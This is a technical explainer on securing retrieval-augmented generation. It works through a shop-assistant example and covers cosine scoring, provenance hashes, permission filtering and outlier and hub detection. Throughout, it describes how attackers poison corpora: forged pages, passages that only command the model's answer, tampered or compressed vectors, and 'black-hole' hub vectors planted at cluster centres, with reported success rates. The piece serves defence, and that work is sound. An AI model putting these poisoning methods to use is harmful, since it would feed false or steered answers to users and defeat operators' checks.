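# Checking embeddings and retrieved passages before a language model reads them

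## How retrieval feeds a language model, and what can be checked on the way

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, lets a language model answer from a collection of documents as well as from what it learned in training. A program searches the collection for passages related to the user's question and places them in the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Firms use RAG for customer-support assistants, for search over internal files and for reference tools in medicine, law and finance. They can update an assistant by editing a page, without retraining the model. However, anyone who can edit a page, or the data the search uses, may be able to change the answer. Operators can therefore place checks between the document store and the model to remove or flag passages before the model reads them.

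### From documents to a prompt

*Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system whose first stage, ingestion, runs offline, before anyone asks a question. A program splits each document into passages, since one vector can hardly represent a whole manual. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, or embedding, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in several common models). Its developers have trained it to give texts with related meanings vectors that lie close together. The vectors and passages go into a datastore, often a vector database. The passages that the system can retrieve make up its corpus.

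The embedding model, or a second model trained alongside it, then turns the question into a vector too. The retriever scores every stored vector against the question's vector and returns the k passages with the highest scores, the top-k. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which set the standard test for attacks on RAG, used k = 5, and many later experiments have kept that number. Some systems add a re-ranker, a slower model that compares the question with each retrieved passage and reorders the list. Finally, a template joins the operator's instructions, the passages and the question into one prompt. The language model receives the prompt as a single stretch of text, which is why a sentence inside a passage can work as an instruction.

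The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

The dot product q · p is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖q‖, the length of q, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

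Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant how many days they have to return an item, and an embedding model that outputs only three numbers turns the question into the vector (2, 1, 2). Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. This vector and the passage vectors below are invented.

| Passage | Vector | Dot product | Length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns policy | (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 3 | 0.89 |
| Cost of return postage | (2, 6, 3) | 16 | 7 | 0.76 |
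| Forged returns policy | (6, 2, 3) | 20 | 7 | 0.95 |
| Job advertisement | (1, 2, −2) | 0 | 3 | 0.00 |

For the returns policy the sum is 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8, and 8 / (3 × 3) is 0.89. With k = 2, the model would read the forged page and the real policy. Ranking the same passages by raw dot product, as Zou and colleagues did by default, would put the postage page above the real policy only because its vector is longer.

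If the system first scales every vector to length 1, the dot product, cosine and straight-line distance all give the same ranking, because the dot product then equals the cosine and the squared distance equals 2 × (1 − cosine). *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) makes this point in reply to *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024), which warned that cosines of learned embeddings can be arbitrary. Some training methods fix the dot products but still allow the vectors to vary in ways that change the cosines. The 2026 paper accepts the warning for models trained on dot products but rejects it for models trained on vectors of length 1. An operator does well to score with the measure used to train the model.

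Even then, the meaning of a given cosine depends on the model. Trained models crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, as *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) explains, so unrelated texts get a high cosine whose level varies by model. If vectors of 768 numbers were spread evenly in all directions, unrelated texts would score near 0, give or take about 0.04. With the embedding model E5, 82.6% of the sentence pairs in a standard similarity test reach 0.8, although people rated those pairs on a scale that starts at "unrelated". Dropping every passage below 0.8 would therefore remove few passages with E5 and perhaps many with another model.

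### Two places for a check

An ingestion check runs once, when a passage or its vector enters the corpus. It can be slow, and it can use the whole document and whatever the operator knows about its source, but the user's question isn't available yet. A query-time check runs on the retrieved passages before the model reads them. It can use the question and the identity of the person asking, and it can compare the passages with each other, but it has to run for every question while the user waits.

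OWASP, which publishes software security advice, tells operators in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* to validate documents before adding them. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *GuardRAG* that nobody can verify every document in a large or constantly changing corpus, and they put their filter between the retriever and the model. Both checks are useful because each has limits. A passage can be harmless in itself but wrong for a particular reader or question, and a check at ingestion can't detect that. A query-time check has only a handful of passages to choose from. If an attacker has filled all five places, it can remove the poisoned passages but has nothing good left to pass on.

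### Five passages about one question

The shop's true return period is 30 days. Asked about it, the assistant retrieves five passages:

- **A** is the policy page, which gives 30 days.
- **B** is a page on return postage that never states the period.
- **C** is a forged policy page that gives 90 days.
- **D** is the policy page with one added sentence, addressed to the model.
- **E** is an internal memo that repeats the 30 days and tells staff when to make exceptions. The customer may not see it.

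A passage is relevant if it is about what the question asks, and sufficient if a reader could answer the question from it. It is true if its claims are correct. It is safe if it contains no instructions to the model and no harmful content, and permitted if the person asking has the right to read it.

| Passage | Relevant | Sufficient alone | True | Safe | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
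| B | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| D | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| E | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Cosine similarity is a rough measure of the first column, and all five passages are about returns. It does not measure the other four.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient when it supports some plausible answer to the question. This definition can be applied without knowing the right answer, and it is meant to allow false passages. Passage C is sufficient because "90 days" is the kind of answer the question calls for. Contradictions can make a context insufficient, so A and C may each be sufficient alone but not together. Similarity scores don't track sufficiency closely, so passage B can easily outrank A. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built pairs of documents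 that differed only in the opening sentence. Both openings named the subject of the question, but only one gave the answer. Across 250 questions, the retriever Contriever, which most poisoning experiments use, tended to score the document *without* the answer higher. Two newer retrievers did better. But when the researchers gave the document without the answer other features that raise scores, such as brevity and repeated names, even the best retrievers picked the document with the answer less than 10% of the time.

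Truth is even harder to check, because A and C may differ in only one number. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question had two answers that differed only in the figure, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The right answer was closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For two-digit whole numbers, such as 30 and 90, the rate was 52.5%, but one model reached 74% on decimals such as 0.8. Near-copies make the problem worse. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), documents that reported different values for the same drug measurement had cosines above 0.97 with one another. On a benchmark with groups of four such documents, retrieval ranked the right one first 20% of the time, slightly below chance.

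Better handling of numbers would not solve the shop's problem. In the test by Deng and colleagues, the question determines which figure is right. "How many days do I have?" contains no figure, and nothing in the words "90 days" marks them as false, so an embedding model would need to have learned the policy. Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, tested whether retrievers have this sort of knowledge. They gave each model the start of a factual text and four continuations, one true and three minimally altered, and instructed it to find the true one. Retrievers usually scored 25–35%, against 25% for guessing. The language models from which developers had built those retrievers scored 60–70% on the same items, so training a model to find related texts seems to remove much of the factual knowledge it had learned.

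A high cosine similarity between two passages also does not show that they agree. Passages A and E agree with each other, and both contradict C. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) point out in *MOLDCAST* that two passages close to a third are also close to each other, but two passages that contradict a third need not contradict each other. If closeness indicated contradiction, A and E would both be close to C and therefore to each other, which would wrongly mark them as contradictory. In practice, all three are close together. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, compared clean and poisoned passages retrieved for the same questions and found that many of the pairs had middle-to-high cosine similarity.

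For D, the added sentence hardly changes what the page is about, so the page's vector should move little. Even a passage that consists entirely of instructions can match a question very well. Zou and colleagues planted passages that contained only a command telling the model which answer to give when asked a certain question. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often need facts from more than one Wikipedia page, these commands made up 99% of the retrieved passages, and the model gave the planted answer to 93% of the questions.

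No experiment is needed to show that cosine similarity can't determine who is allowed to read a passage. If a shop manager and a customer type the same question, the cosine between the question's vector and memo E's vector is the same for both, even if only one of them is allowed to read the memo. The permission information has to come from outside the text, which is why OWASP recommends datastores that record who may read what.

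### What a poisoned passage must do

C is a poisoned passage, which someone placed in the corpus so that the system would retrieve it and answer wrongly. Zou and colleagues derived two conditions for such a passage. The retrieval condition is that the passage must be among the top-k for the target question. The generation condition is that it must lead the model to the attacker's answer. They tested the generation condition by giving the model that passage alone.

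In their comparisons, attacks rarely worked when one condition failed. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries answered from Wikipedia, a passage that merely repeated the question always met the first condition but produced the attacker's answer for only 3% of questions. Text optimised only to steer the model never reached the top five and produced the attacker's answer for 2%. A check can therefore target either condition, by looking for signs that someone wrote a passage to be retrieved or by testing how the passage would affect the answer.

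The original result is now dated, but papers still cite it. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions and planted five passages for each in a corpus of 2,681,468 texts. PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The attack needed no access to the retriever, but the setup favored the attacker because the model read only five passages per question, as many as had been planted. About 96% of what it read was poisoned, so it seldom had a true passage to compare with the false ones.

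Later work on GPT-4o suggests how much this matters. With all five retrieved passages poisoned and no defence, Wei and colleagues measured attack success on 88–98% of questions, depending on the question set. Jiao and colleagues retrieved ten passages, five of them poisoned, and measured 23–40%. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, planted a single passage of the PoisonedRAG type and measured 25–44%. The comparison is rough because the three studies chose questions and counted successes differently. Unpoisoned passages also help weaker models less, and Llama-2-13B still gave the attacker's answer to 77–87% of questions with ten passages. The shop example, with C against three passages that say 30, is closest to the single-passage case. Newer models are still vulnerable in that case. Zhurekbay and colleagues report 40–66% for GPT-5.2 and 30–46% for GPT-5.5, and a passage that presents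 the false answer as a recent update reached 69–91% with GPT-5.5.

### Counting successes and errors

These percentages are attack success rates, the share of targeted questions to which the system gives the attacker's answer. Testing only the question about the return period would show just whether that one attack worked, so a tester would forge a page for each of, say, 100 questions about the shop. If the assistant gave the forged answer to 40 of them, the rate would be 40%.

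Many studies, including *PoisonedRAG*, use string matching, which counts an attack as successful whenever the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply. This rule counts "You have 30 days; one page says 90, but it seems unreliable" as a success for the attacker, even though the reply rejects the false answer. Zou and colleagues checked their counts by hand and found them close, 97% against 98% for PaLM 2, perhaps because their models had so little true text to weigh against the false. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found a larger gap with one poisoned passage per question. Without a defence, string matching counted 60 successes in 100 questions, while a second language model, which judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer, counted 35. With a defence that has the model resolve conflicts between passages, string matching again counted 60, but the judge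 counted only 11. The defence therefore made no difference by string matching but removed about two thirds of the successes counted by the judge, although the judge left about ten replies in each set undecided.

Two further rates describe the check itself. The false-positive rate is the share of good passages that it removes, and the miss rate is the share of bad passages that it lets through. Both are hard to interpret without knowing which passages were counted as bad. If the shop wants to keep anything false, unsafe or forbidden from this customer, A and B are good, and C, D and E are bad. A check that removes B, C and D has then removed one of two good passages, a false-positive rate of 50%, and let through one of three bad ones, a miss rate of 33%. If the shop wants the check to find only false statements, C is the only bad passage. D, whose facts are correct, now counts as good, so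 the same removals give a miss rate of zero and a false-positive rate of two in four.

Papers often report the miss rate and false-positive rate under other names. Jiao and colleagues give the share of poisoned passages removed, which is one minus the miss rate, and the share of clean passages removed, which is the false-positive rate. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, their filter had a miss rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 10% with five poisoned passages per question.

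Attack success is measured per question, not per passage, so neither figure can substitute for it. A poisoned passage that the filter misses may not change the model's answer, and the model can give the attacker's answer without seeing a poisoned passage. On HotpotQA, the same filter removed every poisoned passage that the retriever returned, but GPT-4o still gave the false answer for 8% of the questions. A test should therefore also record how often the model gives that answer when the corpus contains no poisoned passages.

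Most checks score how suspicious a passage looks, and the operator sets the score at which the system drops it. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false-positive rate. For example, a check that removed all five of the shop's passages would miss nothing, but it would also remove the page that tells the customer about the 30 days.

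## Whether a vector matches its text, its source and the reader's permissions

Authenticity checks confirm that the vector is the one the embedding model computes from the stored text, that the text came unchanged from the source on record, and that the person asking has permission to read it. Because they compare records rather than judge content, these checks avoid much of the trade-off between missing bad passages and rejecting good ones. They can still pass a forged page or reject an honest one.

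### The vector and its text

An ingestion program can start with format checks, which take almost no time. It counts the vector's entries, because a vector of 1,024 numbers can't come from a model that outputs 768. It rejects any vector with an entry that is infinite or "not a number" (the result of a calculation such as 0 ÷ 0), because one such entry spoils every score that uses the vector. It also measures the vector's length. A vector of zeros has no direction, so its cosine similarity to other vectors is undefined. A model that scales its output to length 1 should never produce a vector of length 10, which would score ten times too high in a database that ranks by raw dot product.

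Operators need to record the version of the embedding model, because two versions may both output 768 numbers but use them differently. A cosine between their vectors is then meaningless, even though both vectors pass a format check. An operator who changes the model has to embed the whole corpus again, because any vectors left over from the old version will rank more or less at random.

A vector can pass all of these checks and still be unrelated to its text. The job advertisement in the shop's corpus had the vector (1, 2, −2), whose cosine with the question about returns was 0. Suppose someone with access to the database overwrites it with (2, 1, 2), the question's own vector. The advertisement now ranks first with a cosine of 1. Its text hasn't changed, so a program that scans only the text will not detect the tampering. The operator can detect it by embedding the stored text again and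 comparing the result with the stored vector. The model again produces (1, 2, −2), and the cosine between the two vectors is (2 + 2 − 4) / 9 = 0. If the stored vector had not been overwritten, the cosine would be almost exactly 1.

The comparison needs a tolerance. Computers round after each step of a calculation, and different chips may add the same numbers in a different order, so the cosine between an untampered vector and its recomputed copy would not be exactly 1. Suppose the shop accepts any stored vector whose cosine with the recomputed one is at least 0.999, which allows an angle of about 2.6 degrees. Tampering within that limit could raise the postage page's cosine with the question from 0.76 to at most 0.79, still well below the real policy's 0.89. To choose the limit, the operator can embed the same sample of passages on every machine in use and measure how much the vectors differ.

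Many production databases compress their vectors to save memory, and *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that comparing stored vectors with recomputed ones doesn't work for compressed formats. In a toy example, the database scales each vector to length 1 and then rounds every number in it to the nearest half. The returns policy's vector becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.96 with the exact vector, so it fails the 0.999 limit even though nobody has tampered with it. If the shop lowers the limit to 0.95, someone can change the postage page's vector from (0.5, 1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1, 1), which raises its cosine with the question from 0.82 to 0.89 and still passes the check.

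The paper's remedy is comparing the compressed codes directly. The checker compresses the recomputed vector in the same way and gets 0.5 for the last entry, where the database holds 1. Rounding can still flip an entry that lies near a boundary, so a checker may have to allow a few mismatches. *Signed but Steerable* suggests running the check before new vectors become searchable, when one site copies vectors from another, and in periodic background audits. Most of the extra computation is embedding the text again. Many databases also link each vector to some of its neighbours and search by following the links. The check doesn't cover these links, because the text of a passage doesn't determine which ones it should have.

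Detecting changes made after ingestion takes less computation. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that stores a keyed hash with each public passage, which is a short code computed from the vector, the text and a secret key. The system later computes the code again, and if the two codes differ, it treats the entry as tampered with and rolls it back. In the job advertisement example, the old code would no longer match the new vector. But a keyed hash shows only that someone with the key processed this vector and this text together, so an attacker who controls the ingestion program can produce a valid code for a mismatched pair. *Signed but Steerable* points out that digital signatures have the same weakness, because they identify the writer but don't test whether the vector fits the text. Only recomputing the vector from the text tests that, and this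 should happen on a machine that the writer doesn't control.

None of this helps with passage C, the forged policy page that gives 90 days. If C went through the shop's normal ingestion program, its vector is exactly what the model computes from its text, so recomputing the vector confirms a match even though the page is false.

### The text and its source

An operator can also catch C by checking provenance, the record of where a text came from and what has happened to it since. The simplest tool is a content hash, a short code that a program computes from the text alone. Changing "30" to "90" produces a different code. The operator can keep a manifest of approved documents' hashes and exclude any document whose hash is not on it.

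A hash doesn't identify the author, so the publisher or the ingestion program can sign a record containing the hash, the source, the date and the version of the embedding model. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify who signed it. *Data Provenance*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, lists hashes and digital signatures along with validating data through several sources.

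*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested several layers of defence for an assistant that answers questions about building rules. The most effective was a manifest, which excluded unlisted documents without checking their content and stopped every attack that relied on retrieved passages. However, LightRAG also builds a graph of the things and relationships that its documents mention, and it gives the model written descriptions of them. The attacks that still succeeded all came through those descriptions.

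The same study added an amendment that wasn't on the manifest. The filter kept the amendment's passages out of the prompt, but its wording still got in through the graph descriptions for 14 of 16 measurable items. An operator therefore has to apply the manifest before the system builds its graph or writes summaries, as well as at retrieval. The amendment was legitimate, but a provenance filter can't distinguish it from a forged one if neither is on the manifest. This is a serious drawback for building rules, because new amendments are what users most need.

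Provenance checks fail in another way when an attacker takes over an approved source. Suppose a thief steals the password of the employee who maintains the shop's returns page and changes 30 to 90. Passage C now comes from an approved source, and the ingestion program gives it a correct hash and a valid signature. If the system ranks trusted sources higher, it ranks C higher too. The thief may not need access to the shop's systems. Ammann and colleagues note that when a RAG system collects pages from other sites, an attacker can change the pages there. The shop could require a second employee to approve changes to important figures. After an attack, its records would let it find and remove everything the stolen account published.

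The opposite failure affects an honest source with no record. Suppose a manufacturer that has never supplied documents to the shop announces, correctly, that customers have 60 days to return a faulty heater. An allow-list of approved sources excludes the notice. A trust score is more flexible, since it lowers a passage's rank without removing it, but it can have the same effect. Consider the ranking score

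score = 0.60 × similarity + 0.15 × trust

with trust set to 1 for the shop's own pages and 0 for unknown sources. The notice has a similarity of 0.95 with the customer's question and scores 0.57. An outdated page on the shop's own site has a similarity of only 0.80 but scores 0.48 + 0.15 = 0.63, so it ranks higher. Under this formula an unknown source wins only if its similarity is more than 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25 higher. With an embedding model such as E5, whose cosines mostly lie above 0.8, similarity differences are rarely that large. Trust would then settle nearly every contest between a known and an unknown source, unless the system first spread the similarities out.

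The weights in this example come from *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which studies the stored memories of AI agents. The paper also tests a heavier trust weight of 0.35, with 0.45 for similarity, at which the required difference in the formula above would be 0.78. The researchers planted 360 poisoned memories, about 1.2% of the corpus, and labelled them as untrusted. They stress that the label describes the channel through which a text arrived, so harmless text from the same channel would get the same label. To measure how much accuracy is lost by distrusting harmless text, they also built a corpus with no poison, in which the memories containing the right answers were labelled as untrusted. The shop could run the same test by temporarily marking some of its own correct pages as unknown.

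Operators may have to build many of these checks themselves. According to *VectorSmuggle* (2026), the major vector databases do not appear to verify the provenance of stored embeddings by default, or to keep a tamper-evident record of later changes. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the retrieval services from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offers cryptographic provenance for the corpus. All four can cite sources in an answer, but the model generates those citations, so they don't prove that the cited text is unaltered. Researchers have also paid the problem little attention. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counted 64 papers mainly about attacks and only four mainly about protecting or repairing the knowledge base. Two of those four trace a bad answer to the responsible passages after the model has given it.

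### The passage and its reader

Memo E, which tells staff when to make exceptions to the 30 days, has a correct vector and a known source, but the customer is not allowed to read it. To enforce this, the shop has to know who is asking and label each document with who may read it. When the ingestion program splits the memo into passages, it has to copy the label to each one. The vectors need protection too, because attackers can reconstruct much of a text from its embedding. Ammann and colleagues conclude that embeddings deserve the same protection as the original data.

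The system can apply the labels before or after the vector search. If it filters afterwards, it fetches the top k passages and then drops the forbidden ones, which can leave too few. Suppose k = 5 and the public policy page that answers the customer's question ranks ninth, behind eight staff memos about returns. The search returns five memos, the filter removes them all, and the model receives no passages.

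Fetching more passages helps, but the operator has to guess how many. If the customer may read 20% of the passages near the question, ten results leave two on average, and the system would have to fetch 50 to expect ten. Even if permissions were unrelated to rank, about one ten-result search in nine would leave no passages, since 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. Permissions often depend on the subject, as with memos about exceptions, so the filter removes more results for some questions than for others. Filtering before the search avoids the problem because the search ranks only passages that the customer may read, and the policy page comes first.

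Filtering first is also safer. If the filter runs after the search, the memo has already left the database, and a log, cache or re-ranker may hold a copy. Kumar (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Permission*, adds that every program that calls the search must then apply the filter, so a forgotten code path or a debugging script can bypass it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which systems that fetched first and checked permissions later exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of base queries.

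The database itself can enforce the rule. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has a feature called row-level security that adds the permission condition to every query on a table, whoever wrote the query. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) used 50,000 documents to compare a design that keeps vectors and permissions together in PostgreSQL with the common arrangement of a vector database, a separate store for permissions and other metadata, and a cache. The single database eliminated leaks between tenants, the separate customers who share a system, and searches restricted to one tenant took 74% less time.

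However, a search with row-level security can return too few passages. To save time, most large vector searches are approximate and examine only part of the corpus. As Kumar explains, PostgreSQL's vector extension by default collects one set of candidates from its index, then applies the permission rule. The database returns no forbidden rows, but a request for ten passages can return one or none, without an error message. Newer versions of the extension can keep searching until they find enough permitted passages or reach a limit, which is 20,000 entries by default.

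Kumar also describes ways the rule can fail. Some administrator accounts bypass row-level security, so the assistant should never connect through one. If a program does not set the user's identity, the rule should return no rows instead of all of them. And if the language model can write its own database commands, it can change that identity, so a trusted program has to set it for each request.

Operators can also build a separate index for each role, such as customer or manager. Every search then covers only permitted vectors, but a vector shared by ten roles is stored ten times. According to *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026), separate indexes suit readers who are allowed to see a small part of the corpus, while one shared index with a filter is more efficient for readers who are allowed to see most of it. *HONEYBEE* (2025) presents a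 method for finding compromises between the two within the storage the operator can spare.

Some researchers build access rules into the vectors. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes that rotate the vectors differently for each access policy. Rotating a question and a passage the same way preserves the angle between them, so search still works within a policy, while passages under other policies no longer line up with the question. This keeps search results apart but does not by itself keep the contents secret, as the paper's title indicates.

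All of these methods depend on correct labels. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that leaks quickly return when a system has to infer permissions from ordinary language or when the labels contain errors. Even correct permission labels don't show whether a passage is safe. Passage D, the public policy page, is open to everyone but contains an added instruction to the model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly notes that an attacker who can plant instructions in a document with a low security classification needs no special privileges.

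### What official guidance asks for

The 2025 edition of OWASP's entry on vector and embedding weaknesses recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources and regularly auditing the knowledge base for hidden codes and poisoning. It also recommends reviewing any data combined from different sources, labeling documents by access level, strictly partitioning data between groups of users, and keeping retrieval logs that nobody can alter. It does not specify how to test whether a vector matches its text, but recomputing embeddings is one way to carry out the audit.

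OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications on 3 August 2026. Vector and embedding weaknesses rank ninth (Real Python, *OWASP LLM Top 10*). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's review, reports that the entry was eighth in 2025 and that its scope has not changed. A vote among practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents for one quarter. The ranking is relative, so moving down one place doesn't show that the risk has shrunk. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with OWASP, warns that attackers in shared systems may be able to infer facts about other customers' documents even when authentication is in place.

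On 17 November 2026, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published a guide specifically for RAG, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*. It covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of these systems and the risks of external information sources, including how a system accesses, selects and uses them. ANSSI warns that attackers already use some of the published attacks on RAG components.

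## What a normal vector looks like

A vector can match its text and come from a known source, yet still be unusual among the other vectors in the corpus, either as an outlier or as a hub. An outlier lies far from the other vectors. A hub is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many questions, so the system retrieves it often. Operators need separate tests for the two, because a hub often lies near the middle of the corpus, where an outlier test would not flag it.

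### Vectors far from the rest

The simplest outlier test finds each vector's nearest neighbour and flags the vector if that neighbour is far away, which with cosine similarity means a low cosine. On the shop's four invented vectors it gives these results:

| Passage | Nearest neighbour | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Returns policy | Postage page and forged policy (tied) | 0.90 |
| Cost of return postage | Returns policy | 0.90 |
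| Forged returns policy | Returns policy | 0.90 |
| Job advertisement | Returns policy | 0.44 |

The test would flag the harmless job advertisement and pass the forged policy, which is exactly as close to the real policy as the postage page is.

Nearest-neighbour distance treats every direction alike, but clean vectors usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. A small shift in a direction where they hardly vary can be more suspicious than a large shift elsewhere. Covariance-based distance, also called Mahalanobis distance, allows for this. The score of a vector x is

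s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of a set of clean vectors, and the matrix Σ records how much those vectors vary in each direction. Suppose the vectors have two entries, which average 0 and vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.04. The formula becomes x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.04. The vector (3, 0) scores 2.25 and (0, 1) scores 25, although (0, 1) is a third as far from the average.

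A sample of clean passages may happen to show almost no variation in some directions, especially if it contains fewer passages than each vector has entries. Dividing by a variance near zero then gives honest passages enormous scores. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, therefore move every variance towards the average variance:

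Σβ = (1 − β)S + β × (tr(S)/d) × I

S is the covariance matrix of the sample, tr(S)/d is the average variance over the d entries, I is the identity matrix, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how far the variances move toward that average. With β = 0.1, the variances in the example become 3.80 and 0.24, and the two scores become 2.4 and 4.2. The vector (0, 1) still has the higher score, but by a much smaller margin.

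Xian and colleagues tested this distance mainly on medical questions. Each of their poisoned passages was a question followed by other text, such as invented personal details. The added text moved the passage's vector roughly at right angles to the question's vector, so the dot product with the question hardly changed and the passage ranked high. To detect these passages, they measured each passage's distance from clean passages for the questions they wanted to protect. They set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the clean passages' scores, which would flag about 5% of clean passages by mistake. They reported near-perfect detection with almost every combination of corpus, retriever and question set, and the check also removed more than 95% of PoisonedRAG passages.

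The DRS score measures how far a new vector has shifted, using only the directions in which clean vectors barely vary. In the two-entry example, it would ignore the first entry and score the second. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, got much worse results with DRS against PoisonedRAG. It missed 85% of the poisoned passages for general questions, while rejecting 15% of the clean ones, and missed 70% of the poisoned passages for medical questions.

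The two studies used different scores and embedding models, but the choice of clean passages may also explain part of the gap between their results. Xian and colleagues fitted their distance to passages about the same questions that were attacked, whereas Kumar and Sahaym fitted DRS on 20 questions and tested it on 40 others. Operators seldom know which questions an attacker will choose, so Kumar and Sahaym's poorer result is probably closer to what they would see in practice.

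### The embedding model and fluent false text

How well an outlier test works also depends on the embedding model. In *TAD-Bench*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran eight outlier tests on vectors from eight models, using six sets of texts in which about 3% of the items were spam, false claims or abuse. They reported AUROC, the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen bad text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows their results for nearest-neighbour distance with three of the models.

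| Bad texts | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Stella | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| SMS spam | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| False claims about COVID-19 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| False political claims (LIAR2) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

For SMS spam, the test ranked ordinary messages as more suspicious than spam. Cao and colleagues observed that spam forms compact clusters, so a spam message usually has another nearby. An attacker who plants five similar passages for one question would benefit in the same way, because each passage would have four close neighbours.

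Another test, ECOD, measures how extreme each entry of a vector is compared with the same entry in other vectors. With an older OpenAI model, it scored 0.88 on SMS spam and 0.72 on the political claims. With Stella, it scored 0.50 on the political claims, which is no better than guessing. An operator who changes the embedding model therefore has to test the outlier check again, even if the corpus stays the same.

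Cao and colleagues think the outlier tests may have picked up differences in tone and phrasing in the false claims about COVID-19, rather than their falsehood. They also point out that the political claims may need outside knowledge to check. A fluent forgery such as passage C matches the real policy's tone, and its vector should lie very close to the real policy's. Genuine pages about returns lie further apart than those two, so any cut-off low enough to flag C would flag genuine pages too.

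### Why the centre of the corpus attracts questions

Hubs arise because distances are unintuitive when vectors have hundreds of entries. Suppose every passage and question vector has 768 entries that vary independently around 0 with a variance of 1. The squared distance from a vector to the centre is the sum of 768 squares that average 1, so it is about 768, give or take 39. The difference between two vectors has a variance of 2 in each entry, so the squared distance between them is about 1,536, give or take 78.

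A question therefore lies about 1.4 times as far from a typical passage as from the centre. For a passage to be closer to the question than the centre is, its squared distance from the question would have to be almost ten standard deviations below the average, which would practically never happen even among a million passages.

The centre is empty for the same reason. Almost every passage has a squared distance near 768 from it, and practically none is near 0. If someone plants a vector there, it becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every question. This would not work if vectors had only 10 entries. The squared distance from a question would then be about 10, give or take 4.5, to the centre and about 20, give or take 9, to a passage, which means many passages would be closer to the question than the centre is.

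*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls planting vectors in this empty region a Black-Hole Attack. Its simulations agreed with the arithmetic. With 10 entries, the centre was almost never the nearest neighbour, but with 1,000 it could be the nearest neighbour of every vector.

Real embeddings form clusters by topic, so the centre of the whole corpus can be far from any one topic. In tests on real vectors, the overall centre's advantage faded as the corpus grew. But when Li and colleagues divided the corpus into clusters of about 100 vectors, the centre of a cluster was closer by cosine similarity than any stored vector in at least 74% of cases.

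They then planted vectors, equal to 1% of the corpus, near the centres of more than 3,000 clusters. With Contriever, the planted vectors made up 77% of the top ten results on HotpotQA, 55% on MS MARCO and 53% on Natural Questions.

An ordinary outlier test can make this problem worse. Clean vectors with 768 entries score about 768 on average by covariance-based distance, while a vector at the centre of the corpus scores 0 and would therefore look the most normal.

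Recomputing each vector from its text would expose these entries, because Li and colleagues constructed the vectors first and attached text afterwards. However, an attacker can pass this check by searching for a text whose real vector lies near a chosen point. Pathak and Sharma (2026) made hubs this way in *When Global Gating Is Enough*. The vectors of their texts had an average cosine of 0.86 with the ideal hub vector, but the texts were strings of word fragments that did not read as sentences.

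### Counting how often a passage comes back

To find hubs, an operator can run many queries through the search and count how often each passage comes back. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that does this, which Cisco released as open-source software. In the paper's tests, the scanner used 10,000 sample queries, half of them the vectors of randomly chosen documents and half the centres of clusters of similar documents. It can also use real questions if the operator has them. The scanner retrieves the 20 nearest vectors for each query and counts each document's appearances, or hits, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches.

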